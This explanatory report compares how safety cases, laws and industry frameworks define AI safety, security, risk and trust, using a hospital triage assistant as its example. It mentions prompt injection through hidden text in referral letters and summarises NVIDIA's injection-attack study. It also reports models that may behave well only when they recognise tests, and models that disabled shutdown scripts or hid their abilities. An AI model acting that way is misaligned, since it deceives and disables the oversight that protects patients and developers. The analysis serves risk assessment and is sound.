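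A flaw could also mean the true risk is lower than reported, but Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already extremely low, nearly any other value is higher. The hospital's figure of 1 in 10,000 can fall by at most 1 in 10,000 but rise by much more.

The inputs are still guesses, as they were for Hansson's unsinkable boat. If the chance of failure under a flawed argument is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the overall chance falls to about 1.5 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values are rarely available, but argue that even crude ones can change how people see a risk. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a low figure is too precise than for finding the correct one.

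Even 95% confidence in an argument is hard to reach. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a case about cyber misuse with seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence overall, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% in each, overall confidence would be only 70%. They note that arguments with several independent lines of support might reach higher confidence.

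### One case or two

The triage case puts safety and security under one claim, but in industry the two kinds of case have mostly developed separately. Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, proposes a middle course, the Safety-Security Assurance Framework. Safety and security teams keep their own methods and arguments but exchange information at set points. The technical part of the framework has five steps:

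1. The teams agree on shared goals, a dictionary of terms and the points at which they will exchange information.
2. Each team plans its own work and notes what information it lacks.
3. Each team builds its own argument.
4. The teams link their results, for instance by connecting an attack to the hazard it could cause.
5. When something changes, they follow the links and update both arguments.

Johnson illustrates the links with an insulin pump. A safety diagram of possible failures includes a malicious command that makes the pump deliver too much insulin, and a security diagram shows how an attacker could send that command. In 2016, three weaknesses in a real pump, the Animas OneTouch Ping, became public. The pump did not encrypt its messages, and a remote attacker could impersonate the device paired with it and trigger a dose. With a link between the diagrams, an analyst can trace these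 weaknesses to the safety claim they undermine, that the maker has adequately controlled the danger of an overdose, but must still decide how to respond.

A joint team might notice such connections without formal links, and it would not produce two contradictory documents. Johnson replies that safety and security have different goals, styles of argument and attitudes to risk, so a single argument is hard to build. Work on the two may also start months apart, and security information changes faster because of attackers. Separate arguments therefore seem more practical for a large vendor, but a small clinic with one computer specialist would gain little from dividing that person's work.

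At the triage desk, the teams could exchange information before every update, after every change in staffing and whenever someone finds a new attack. Suppose the security team learns that hidden text in a referral letter can move a patient to the top of the list. Everyone else moves down, so the safety team can no longer rely on its 10,000 tests with ordinary records. If the security team didn't share what it had learned, the safety team might keep citing those tests for months.

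The framework's weak point is that experts have to identify the links. If nobody has connected an attack to a hazard, news of the attack will not prompt anyone to update the safety argument. Johnson's own partial evaluation found the framework somewhat useful for modelling these relationships and finding organisational gaps.

### Whether assurance cases make systems safer

A safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan drew attention to this danger. Habli and colleagues reply that a safety case should be a shared way of managing safety, not just a document. This is good advice, but it doesn't show that the method works in a careless organisation. Managers who cut a night shift without asking who would check the waiting room could also sign a safety case without reading it. A regulator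 could ask them for a defeater that changed one of their decisions.

Habli and colleagues also concede that organisations adopt safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. Such evidence would be hard to collect. British industries often adopted safety cases after a disaster and as part of a new style of regulation, so a later fall in accidents could have several causes.

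The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. This reply is convincing if developers start the case early, but Greenblatt's concern is justified if they write it after deciding to release a model.

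AI also makes strong claims harder to support. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that testing alone cannot establish that failures are extremely rare, and that engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for AI at present, so they would trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler safeguards. For example, the hospital could send every adult with very low blood pressure straight to a nurse, regardless of the model's ranking. An engineer can check that rule completely, but such rules are much harder to write for a general-purpose chatbot.

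### How AI developers use safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that companies and governments use safety cases for the most advanced models. Early work often argued that a model was too weak to cause severe harm. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) considered such arguments sufficient for certain severe risks from the models of the time, but expected more capable models to need other kinds of evidence.

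*Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that this work has focused on the moment of release. It points out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design process, not because the aircraft don't crash in tests. AI developers could similarly record which dangerous material they removed from the training data, and why.

OpenAI has since extended the idea to training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives details of the guidelines, which OpenAI was still putting into practice:

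- Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the case, and the training team has to respond.
- Each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run.
- If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The written dissent resembles the search for defeaters in *Assurance 2.0*, and the pause would keep the company from relying on an outdated case. But the dissenters and the leaders with vetoes all work for a company that wants to finish its models.

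Anthropic's risk reports have a similar structure. The section on misalignment (the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions) in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains eight numbered claims. One is that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Four sub-claims support it, including ones about experience with earlier models and the results of an alignment assessment. Another claim is that the company has considered the threats sufficiently, a kind of side claim that the triage case also needs.

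Anthropic also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. This is a serious defeater because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could undermine several sub-claims at once. The report includes a review by Anthropic's model Claude. This review may catch ordinary mistakes, but it is weak evidence against Claude's own misalignment, since a misaligned model could also write a reassuring review.

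These arguments can affect large commercial decisions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had concluded it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Outside review is especially important here because Anthropic wrote the argument and benefited from its conclusion. In April, Anthropic had authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

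OpenAI's published principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is sensible when an assessor finds a weakness that attackers could exploit. But a hospital that had built its triage assistant on the model would meanwhile be relying on an assurance case that the assessor already knew to be flawed. A private warning to such customers would let them add checks without telling attackers about the weakness.

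## How laws and standards combine the terms

Official texts affect how a vendor has to judge its triage assistant, even if it never writes an assurance case for the product. These texts use the same terms but start from different ones. EU law starts from risk. The main US framework starts from trustworthiness and makes safety and security parts of it. China's framework starts from *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security.

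### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a guide from a German regulator, the rules become stricter as the risk rises. The Act has four main groups of rules for AI systems, as well as separate rules for general-purpose models:

- It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. In July 2026, the EU added systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.
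- High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
- Some systems have transparency duties. For example, people must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot.
- Most other systems, such as spam filters, face few or no rules.

A system's group depends mainly on what the system is for, so nobody has to calculate a probability to find it. A system is high-risk if its use appears on a list in the Act. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices. The list includes emergency patient triage, so designs A and B are both high-risk, as would be a design that never missed anyone. With a list, the vendor can know its duties before it has any data on failures, but a dangerous use can escape the strictest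 rules if lawmakers did not think of it.

A vendor can sometimes exempt a system with a listed use by showing that it poses no significant risk. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a triage assistant profiles patients when it uses personal records to assess their health.

The EU AI Act aims to protect "health, safety and fundamental rights". Safety is therefore one of three protected interests, which is narrower than freedom from unacceptable risk of any harm. Security appears mainly as a requirement for high-risk systems, alongside accuracy and robustness. The Act's definition of risk does not include uncertainty, so two assistants with the same estimated miss rate have the same risk, even if one estimate is based on a year of records and the other on a short test.

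The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A triage assistant that is also a medical device belongs to both groups, so its vendor would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

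The amendments also changed the definition of a safety component to exclude tools that serve only convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger people's health and safety. A vendor therefore couldn't avoid the definition by describing a triage component as a way to shorten queues, because patients can die if it ranks them wrongly.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time. This criticism is fair for the triage vendor, because the wording of the article on risk management did not change, but less fair for makers of machinery, whose AI systems will mostly come under their own sector's law.

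The delay affects patients because a design already on sale when the duties begin can generally stay on sale without meeting them until the vendor changes it significantly. This spares vendors from redoing old work but gives them a reason to put off a major safety improvement.

### The NIST framework and the ISO/IEC standards

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems: safety; security and resilience; reliable performance; accountability and transparency; outputs that people can explain and interpret; protection of privacy; and fairness, including the management of harmful bias.

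Trustworthiness is the broad concept here, and an organisation manages risks in order to increase it. This work has four functions: govern (setting rules and responsibilities), map (working out the context and possible harms), measure (measuring those harms) and manage (deciding what to do about them).

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical" and counts who operates a system, and in what social context, among the sources of risk. A hospital that follows the framework should therefore treat a cut in night staffing as a change in the risk from its AI assistant. But the framework is voluntary and sets no limit on acceptable risk, so two hospitals could both follow it carefully while one accepts 2 deaths a year and the other accepts 20.

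The framework is also under revision. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The published instruction does not mention the fairness characteristic, so it is hard to predict how much that characteristic will change. A government can therefore change which harms an official text covers without changing the definition of risk.

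The international standards bodies ISO and IEC divide the subject among several documents. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risks and builds on ISO's general definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which makes uncertainty the more basic term. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how organisations manage AI, and auditors can certify organisations that meet them.

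All three are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. From an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the hospital could learn that the vendor has a process for finding and treating risks, but not how many urgent patients the assistant misses. ISO defines risk in terms of an organisation's objectives, which fits EU law badly because the AI Act concerns harm to patients whatever those objectives are. The EU has therefore asked European standards bodies to write their own standards. Once the EU has officially recognised such a standard, a vendor that meets it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

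### China's framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) comes from China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, which published it in September. It sorts risks into three classes:

- Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment.
- Application risks arise when people use or misuse AI, including AI agents and robots.
- Derivative risks are wider effects on society, culture and the environment, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

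TC260 groups accidents with attacks. For example, its inherent risks of models include both invented answers and malicious instructions hidden in the input. An accidental ranking error and a referral letter with instructions hidden in white text would both belong in this class, so the hospital could classify them without knowing anyone's intentions. TC260 also extends *anquan* to national security by listing foreign export controls on chips and software among the supply-chain risks.

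The committee has taken autonomous AI more seriously over time. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that an earlier roadmap showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The new version describes reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts or hid their abilities during tests, and includes an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

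The framework grades risks by the setting in which people use a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The 2025 version has five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. China Briefing reports that a draft national standard of July 2026 also has five levels, based on the probability of a risk and the severity of its impact. The most serious applicable level determines the overall grade. If the triage assistant posed a low risk to computer systems but a major one to patients, its overall grade would be "major".

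The framework is voluntary, but in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. Similarly, according to China Briefing, regulators often use recommended national standards to judge whether companies comply with binding laws. A Chinese vendor that ignored the framework would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

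| Text | Status in late 2026 | Basic concept | What derives from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with most high-risk duties still to start | Risk to health, safety and fundamental rights | Duties, including those on cybersecurity |
| NIST framework 1.0 | Voluntary, under revision | Trustworthiness | Safety and security, as two of its characteristics |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Voluntary guidance | Uncertainty about objectives | Risk |
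| China's framework 3.0 | Not mandatory, but a benchmark | *Anquan* | Classes and grades of risk |

### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

The EU says the AI Act should promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that lawmakers equated trustworthiness with the acceptability of a system's risks. They think the EU has too simple a concept of trust and oversells what the Act can achieve.

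The review covered research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector. It drew a set of variables from work on trust in general, used them to organise the studies of public-sector AI, and compared the findings with EU policy. As a narrative review, it interpreted the studies without combining their results into one figure. Such a review can show that a concept leaves out things that matter to people, but it can't predict how much the Act will raise or lower trust.

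Their objection, applied to a hospital, runs as follows:

1. Under the Act, the assistant may go on sale once experts judge that its remaining risks are acceptable, and the EU presents such systems as trustworthy.
2. Patients' trust also depends on the institutions that use and supervise the assistant, and on the people who design and run it.
3. An assistant can therefore pass the legal test while patients have good reasons to distrust the hospital. Patients may also trust a system that doesn't deserve it because it carries an official mark.

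The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) explains that institutional trust concerns the legitimacy of government institutions. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 does not measure that legitimacy. Patients might also want to know whether the regulator is independent of the vendor, whether anyone will answer a complaint, and whether managers plan to use the rankings to cut staff. Hospitals can't answer these questions by improving the model.

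Laux and colleagues also object to who decides whether an AI is trustworthy. The Regulatory Review reports that under the proposed law, developers would decide this for their own AI by assessing its risks. Laux and colleagues prefer a more participatory approach. At the hospital, patients and nurses could help decide how many missed patients are too many, which is a question of values as well as a technical one. But participation doesn't guarantee fairness, because a panel drawn mostly from the majority could accept an assistant that serves a minority badly.

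The best defence of the legal approach is that a law can require evidence about a product but cannot order anyone to trust it. An inspector can check a vendor's risk assessment much more easily than they can judge the legitimacy of a health system. A patient who arrives at a hospital unconscious cannot assess the hospital's institutions either, so she depends on someone having judged the risks in advance.

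Besides limiting risk, the Act gives people some of what institutional trust requires. Hospitals must tell patients when they use a listed high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. Patients can ask for an explanation of the assistant's role if a decision based on its output significantly affects them and, in their view, harms their health, safety or rights. They can also complain to a supervisory authority.

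This argument is convincing for acceptable risk as a condition for selling a product, but less so for the word "trustworthy", because a vendor can meet the condition while the hospital using its product gives patients little reason for trust. The EU could keep every duty in the Act and promise only that high-risk systems have acceptable risks in their stated use.

### Probability, severity and fundamental rights

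Engineers developed methods based on probability and severity to analyze accidents, which people can count. These methods are harder to apply to fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment.

Suppose the assistant shortens the wait of 90,000 patients by 5 minutes each and lengthens the wait of the 10,000 patients from one ethnic group by 20 minutes each, with no effect on anyone's health. It saves the first group 7,500 hours and adds about 3,300 hours to the second group's waits. Total waiting time falls, but each member of the ethnic group has a right to equal treatment, and the time other patients save is not evidence that the hospital has respected that right. Under EU discrimination law, a court could ask whether the hospital had a legitimate aim and whether the longer waits were an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. If the vendor could have saved nearly as much time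 without the longer waits, they were not necessary, however large the total saving.

An assessor could take the probability of harm to be the chance that the group will wait longer on average, which is practically certain, or the chance that a court would find unlawful discrimination, which is perhaps only 30%. The severity is just as hard to settle, because a 20-minute wait is a small burden but racial discrimination is a serious wrong.

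Supporters of the legal definition can reply that it doesn't require exact numbers. An assessor can judge severity by how many people a practice affects, how badly, and whether anyone can undo the damage. This is a sensible way to decide which problems to investigate first, but it is a mistake to treat a low score as permission to violate somebody's rights.

The Act partly deals with this by requiring public bodies and private providers of public services to separately assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most listed high-risk systems. A hospital would have to describe which groups the assistant may affect, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee it and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong.

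The July amendments let a hospital reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment, and the European Union plans a questionnaire to simplify the work. This saves time where the two assessments overlap. However, an assessment focused on who can see patients' records may miss that one group waits longer, so the hospital would still need to compare waiting times.

### "As far as possible" or reasonable

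Lawmakers also disagreed about how far vendors must reduce a risk, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The European Commission wanted vendors to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, and then to take further measures against any that remained. The European Parliament wanted the test to be what was "reasonably" acceptable. The research the institute summarises favoured the Parliament's approach as more compatible with the aims of trustworthy AI and with a proportionate burden on companies.

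Reasonableness has a long history in other areas of law. In a US case of 1947, Judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. This is expected loss used as a legal test. British safety law is stricter. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and a court held in 1949 that they may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

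The table applies these tests to three possible improvements to the triage assistant over ten years. It assumes that saving a life is worth €5 million and that each improvement is technically feasible.

| Improvement | Cost | Expected lives saved | Hand's test | Gross disproportion | As far as technically feasible, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better handling of missing readings | €2 million | 10 | Required | Required | Required |
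| A second model as a check | €8 million | 1 | Not required | Probably required | Required |
| A complete redesign | €50 million | 0.2 | Not required | Not required | Required |

The redesign shows the problem with a literal duty to do everything possible. It costs €250 million per expected life saved, and the hospital could save many more patients by spending that money on nurses. The best argument for the strict wording is that it ignores costs, so vendors, who know their costs better than regulators do, cannot avoid improvements by exaggerating them. The strict wording also avoids putting a price on a life, which many people find offensive, though a hospital with a limited budget already does so implicitly.

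The final Act is a compromise. Vendors must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible", and somebody must judge the remaining risk acceptable. The same article covers only risks that a vendor can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, but it does not apply the word "reasonably" to the judgement of acceptability. A vendor could therefore argue that a redesign is not a reasonable way to reduce a risk, while a strict regulator could answer that it is technically feasible. The amendments of July 2026 did not settle this, though they allow the Commission to limit the duty where product law already gives equal or better protection.

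Medical device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. A manufacturer could therefore reject a check that delayed every ranking by ten minutes and harmed more patients than it saved. Under this wording, high cost alone is a much weaker reason to reject a check.

### The triage assistant under each text

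The same assistant would face quite different duties depending on where the hospital network was.

| | EU AI Act, once its duties apply | NIST and ISO/IEC | China's framework and draft standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | High-risk | No fixed class | One of five levels, with health care and decision support among the factors |
| Who judges the remaining risk | The vendor, probably with an outside assessor because the assistant is a medical device | The organisation itself | The company, with outside checks and reviews by regulators |
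| The hospital's main task | Competent human oversight, monitoring and usually a rights assessment | To manage risk in its own context | To match its precautions to the grade |
| Consequence of ignoring it | Fines or removal from the market | None by itself | None directly, but regulators may use it as a benchmark |

In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a researcher at a Chinese cyberspace institute describes the Chinese combination of companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. In the EU, the arrangements for medical devices could still change, because the European Commission (2025) proposed amending the AI Act's list of product laws as part of a reform of medical device rules. The assistant should remain high-risk even if that list changes, because the Act separately lists emergency triage as a high-risk use.

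The EU's list classes a triage assistant as high-risk however many hospitals use it, while China's grading takes scale of use into account. In China, a vendor whose faulty update could reach fifty hospital networks could therefore face stricter measures than a vendor with one customer. Grading by scale suits design B, whose main danger is a faulty update.

EU law addresses the case of the hospital that cut its night shift most clearly. Once the high-risk duties apply, the hospital must assign oversight of the assistant to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who is formally in charge of the rankings but has 40 patients and no time to look at them would hardly meet that requirement. Under the NIST framework, managers should notice the same problem when they map how the hospital uses the assistant, but they could record the risk, accept it and leave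 the night shift as it is.

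## Integrated frameworks from researchers and companies

Laws and standards give the hospital duties on risk, human oversight and cybersecurity, but mostly do not cover how a failure in one of these areas can cause a failure in another. Researchers and companies have tried to describe these connections in frameworks that combine several of the five terms.

### Trust, risk and liability

Mo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents*, propose the Trust, Risk and Liability framework for AI agents. It consists of three systems:

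- The trust system covers social factors, such as culture and brand, and technical ones, such as privacy and explainability. An agent should be dependable, controllable and "alignable" with people's values and goals.
- The risk system ranks what could go wrong and matches each level of risk with a response.
- The liability system divides responsibility among the people and organisations involved, and holds them to it.

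Each system influences the other two, which makes six influences. The table shows the support that Mo and colleagues offer for each.

| Stated influence | Support |
|---|---|
| Responsible agents earn more trust | A psychology study of responsibility and trust between people |
| Trust reduces the need for accountability mechanisms | None |
| Risk triggers accountability, and higher risks need higher liability | A post on the blogging site Medium |
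| Accountability makes people manage risks better | A study of people's motivation to manage risks they have created |
| Higher risk makes people less ready to trust | A study of university students' use of electronic wallets |
| Trust reduces the cost of managing risk | None |

The two influences without a source are also the most dangerous to act on, because both suggest that trust lets an organisation take fewer precautions. This is sensible only if the system deserves the trust. Mo and colleagues distinguish subjective trust from objective trustworthiness, but blur the two when they describe these influences. The managers who cut the night shift may well have trusted the assistant, and they saved the cost of a nurse, but they left nobody to notice the woman with sepsis.

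The framework also doesn't include the strength of each influence. More trust leads to fewer checks, fewer checks lead to more risk, and more risk leads to less trust. Without the strengths, nobody can tell whether this loop settles at a sensible level of checking or settles only after patients have died.

Mo and colleagues apply the framework to one hypothetical case, an agent that makes phone calls for its user. At the lowest of four risk levels, the agent calls on its own. At the second, it looks for safer options in the user's past calls. At the third, the user chooses a service with enough insurance, and at the highest, the user goes without the call. The third response suits financial losses better than injuries, because insurance could compensate a patient's family after a death but wouldn't get the patient treated sooner.

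If the agent misunderstands a command, Mo and colleagues expect the agent to take the largest share of responsibility, ahead of the user and the company that made it. But software can't pay damages or hire a nurse, so that share would fall on nobody. Their more useful method is to check whether each party caused the damage and could reasonably have foreseen it. A vendor that skipped its tests would probably meet both conditions, but a nurse with 40 patients and no warning might meet neither.

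Despite its title, the paper covers security mainly through technical factors of trust, such as privacy and protection against counterfeits, rather than as one of the three systems.

### Trust, risk and security management

The research and advisory company Gartner promotes AI trust, risk and security management, or TRiSM. Gartner's *Tackling Trust, Risk and Security in AI Models* defines TRiSM by its aims, which include trustworthiness, fairness, reliability and data protection. TRiSM is also the name of a market, and Gartner's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)* describes four layers of technology that help a company apply its AI policies. The two layers that are new to AI are governance and tools that inspect an AI system's activity while people use it. A hospital could use the guide to decide what technology to buy, but the guide explains little about how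 trust depends on risk.

There is also little evidence of how well TRiSM works. ITPro's *Gartner urges CISOs to adopt new forms of trust and risk management* reports Gartner's estimate that companies using it could do up to 50% better on AI adoption, business goals and user satisfaction, but "up to 50%" could also mean almost no improvement.

Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, extend the approach to groups of AI agents that work together. They define trust as a user's willingness to rely on a system. A trustworthy system deserves that trust because it consistently behaves in a safe, fair and predictable way. The framework has four main pillars, with governance sometimes listed as a fifth:

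- Explainability lets people trace which agent did what, and why.
- ModelOps is the management of models from development to retirement. It includes tests before each release, records of every version and a way to return to an old one.
- Application security protects agents from hostile instructions and impostors.
- Model privacy protects personal data, including data that agents share with each other.

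ModelOps addresses the main danger of design B, a faulty update, more directly than a general duty to manage risk does. The measures that Raza and colleagues propose are weaker. They suggest a trustworthiness score:

T = (C + R + I) / S

C is the accuracy of the agent's outputs, R its consistency, I its rapport with the user, and S how far it pursues its own goals over the user's. The scales are unspecified, so suppose each quantity runs from 1 to 10. An accurate but brusque triage assistant with C = 9, R = 9, I = 3 and S = 3 scores 7. A charming one that is often wrong, with C = 3, R = 6, I = 9 and S = 2, scores 9. A hospital that chose by score would pick the more dangerous assistant, because high rapport can offset low accuracy in the formula.

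Raza and colleagues also propose an overall score, which is a weighted sum of trustworthiness, explainability, user experience and coordination between agents. The sum has no separate term for security, although the framework's name includes it. They warn that a single number can hide a weakness, and advise reporting the component scores as well.

Gartner's own extension to agents is the "guardian agent", which supervises other agents. Gartner (2025) predicted that they would make up 10–15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. According to Holistic AI, a vendor in this market, Gartner recommends them because AI agents "simply can't be trusted to follow instructions as intended". Guardian agents are AI agents too, so the same doubt applies to them. Raza and colleagues describe a software project in which planning, coding and testing agents all approved a faulty design, because they checked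 only each other's work. A guardian with a narrow task and its own source of information could still be useful. For example, it could compare the assistant's rankings with patients' later diagnoses.

### Security as the foundation for safety

Tallam (2025), in *Security-First AI*, argues that organisations should put security before safety. Security here means protecting data, models and the processes around them from attackers. Safety means that a system works as intended and does not inadvertently cause harm. The argument has three steps:

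1. Safety measures, such as audits and explanations, depend on data, models and records.
2. An attacker who can change these can defeat the safety measures.
3. So organisations should first secure their systems, then add safety measures, and keep improving both.

The first two steps are convincing, because an auditor who works from falsified records may approve a system that is killing patients. But these steps show only that safety needs some security, not that every security measure should come first. A faulty update from the vendor can also make a perfectly secure system unsafe.

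The right order depends on the size of the risks. Suppose the network can afford either extra night nurses, who would catch 6 of the 10 urgent patients missed each year, or better protection of its records. An attack would cause 200 missed patients, and the protection would reduce that number by 150. If p is the yearly chance of an attack, the protection would prevent an average of 150p misses a year, so it is the better choice only if p is above 4%. This assumes that an attacker would strike when the nurses were busy elsewhere.

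In its market guide, Gartner forecasts that, through 2026, at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from breaches of a company's own policies, such as oversharing information, or from misguided AI behaviour. This gives some reason to doubt that attackers are the main problem, but the forecast is only about the number of transactions, and a single attack could do more harm than many careless acts.

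Tallam proposes useful measures of security, including how much accuracy a system loses under attack and how long it takes to recover. The paper doesn't test whether organisations that put security first have fewer accidents.

### Two companies' definitions

In late 2025, Cisco and NVIDIA each published a framework covering both safety and security. The companies chose their own definitions, which differ.

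The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) treats safety and security as complementary parts of one risk framework. AI security protects systems from unauthorised use and from attacks on their availability and integrity. It also ensures accountability, because agents increasingly act with people's permissions. AI safety helps ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values.

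The framework is mainly a detailed catalogue. It lists 19 attacker goals, 40 techniques and 112 variants of those techniques, which a security team could use to plan tests. For safety, it lists 25 kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech, malware and unauthorised medical advice. None of these categories covers discrimination, so the list is much narrower than Cisco's definition of safety, which includes fairness. For example, a triage assistant could rank one ethnic group too low without producing any content on the list.

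NVIDIA's *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) treats safety as broader than security. It defines safety as preventing or reducing unacceptable outcomes for people, organisations or society, whether accidental or adversarial. Security protects the system against adversaries, so security failures are one cause of safety failures. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of a harm, given the context and the controls in place.

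These definitions fit together well, but Ghosh and colleagues then use "safety" and "security" interchangeably because failures of either can hurt users. The main case study focused on adversarial misuse, but a hospital that read only that NVIDIA had tested an agent's safety might assume the tests covered accidents.

The study used NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web and writes reports. Ghosh and colleagues, some of whom worked at the security company Lakera, put attacks either in the user's request or in the material the assistant retrieved. They ran 21 attacks in each of 22 scenarios, five times per attack, for 2,310 runs. They scored the attack at three stages of each run, from 0 (no success) to 1 (full success).

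| Source of the attack | Average score at the first stage | Average score in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Retrieved material | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Attacks in retrieved material lost more than half their strength as the assistant revised its report, while attacks in the request did not. This is good evidence that the danger depends on both the model and how an attack moves through the whole system. The small rise from 0.42 to 0.44 means little, because an AI judge did much of the scoring and matched human judgments exactly on only 77% of a sample of outputs.

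In a few scenarios, Ghosh and colleagues also told the assistant not to include links or text unrelated to the topic. The average score fell by about half, but at least one attack still succeeded in every scenario. For a hospital facing an attacker who can keep trying, the attacks that still succeed matter more than the average score. Ghosh and colleagues didn't measure whether the instruction made the reports less useful.

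### ASTRA and systemic risks

In *ASTRA*, Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) present a framework for India, where they think Western lists overlook risks such as caste bias and poor internet connections. They describe risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, but add that people often cannot estimate how likely AI failures are, so they would assess severity even without a reliable probability.

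ASTRA defines an AI safety risk as a hazard from a design flaw that makes a system depart from its intended function. Aggarwal and colleagues decide whether a risk qualifies by asking if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. Bias from unrepresentative data qualifies. A user's malicious deepfake also qualifies, because a new version could have better safeguards. A failure caused by the destruction of a data centre does not qualify.

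The test is easy to use, but the word "conceivably" makes it very broad. Although a software update cannot restore a night shift, it could add an alarm that sounds whenever nobody has examined a low-ranked patient for an hour. The staffing cut would then count as an AI safety risk, and managers might wait for the vendor to solve a problem they could solve themselves.

Aggarwal and colleagues deliberately leave out systemic risks that better technology alone cannot solve:

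- the gradual loss of people's ability to think and remember for themselves
- job losses across the economy
- digital addiction
- the concentration of data and computing power in a few foreign countries, unless it causes an observable incident in a particular Indian system
- a flood of artificial media that leaves people without shared facts
- AI systems that escape human control or pursue a badly chosen goal at any cost

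They exclude the more speculative of these because there is no evidence of them in India's present public systems. This keeps the list practical, but they don't apply the rule consistently. The detailed table of risks includes unemployment, the concentration of computing power and lawyers' loss of skill through overreliance on AI. Whether the framework covers the nurses' loss of skill therefore depends on which part of the paper a hospital follows.

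The 37 classes of risk are based mainly on examples from education and lending, with some from other areas, such as law and policing. Aggarwal and colleagues have yet to study health care systematically, so a hospital would need to add its own examples. In one lending example, fraudsters send slightly different applications until they discover that the lender's AI favours a certain email provider, and then use that provider for fake applications. An attacker could probe the triage assistant in a similar way.

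### The frameworks compared

The table counts only terms that a framework defines, not those it merely uses.

| Framework | Terms defined | Main relation | Uncertainty | What it measures | Test in an organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, Risk and Liability | Trust | Trust, risk and liability cause changes in each other | Not explicit | Levels of risk and shares of responsibility | None, only a hypothetical phone call |
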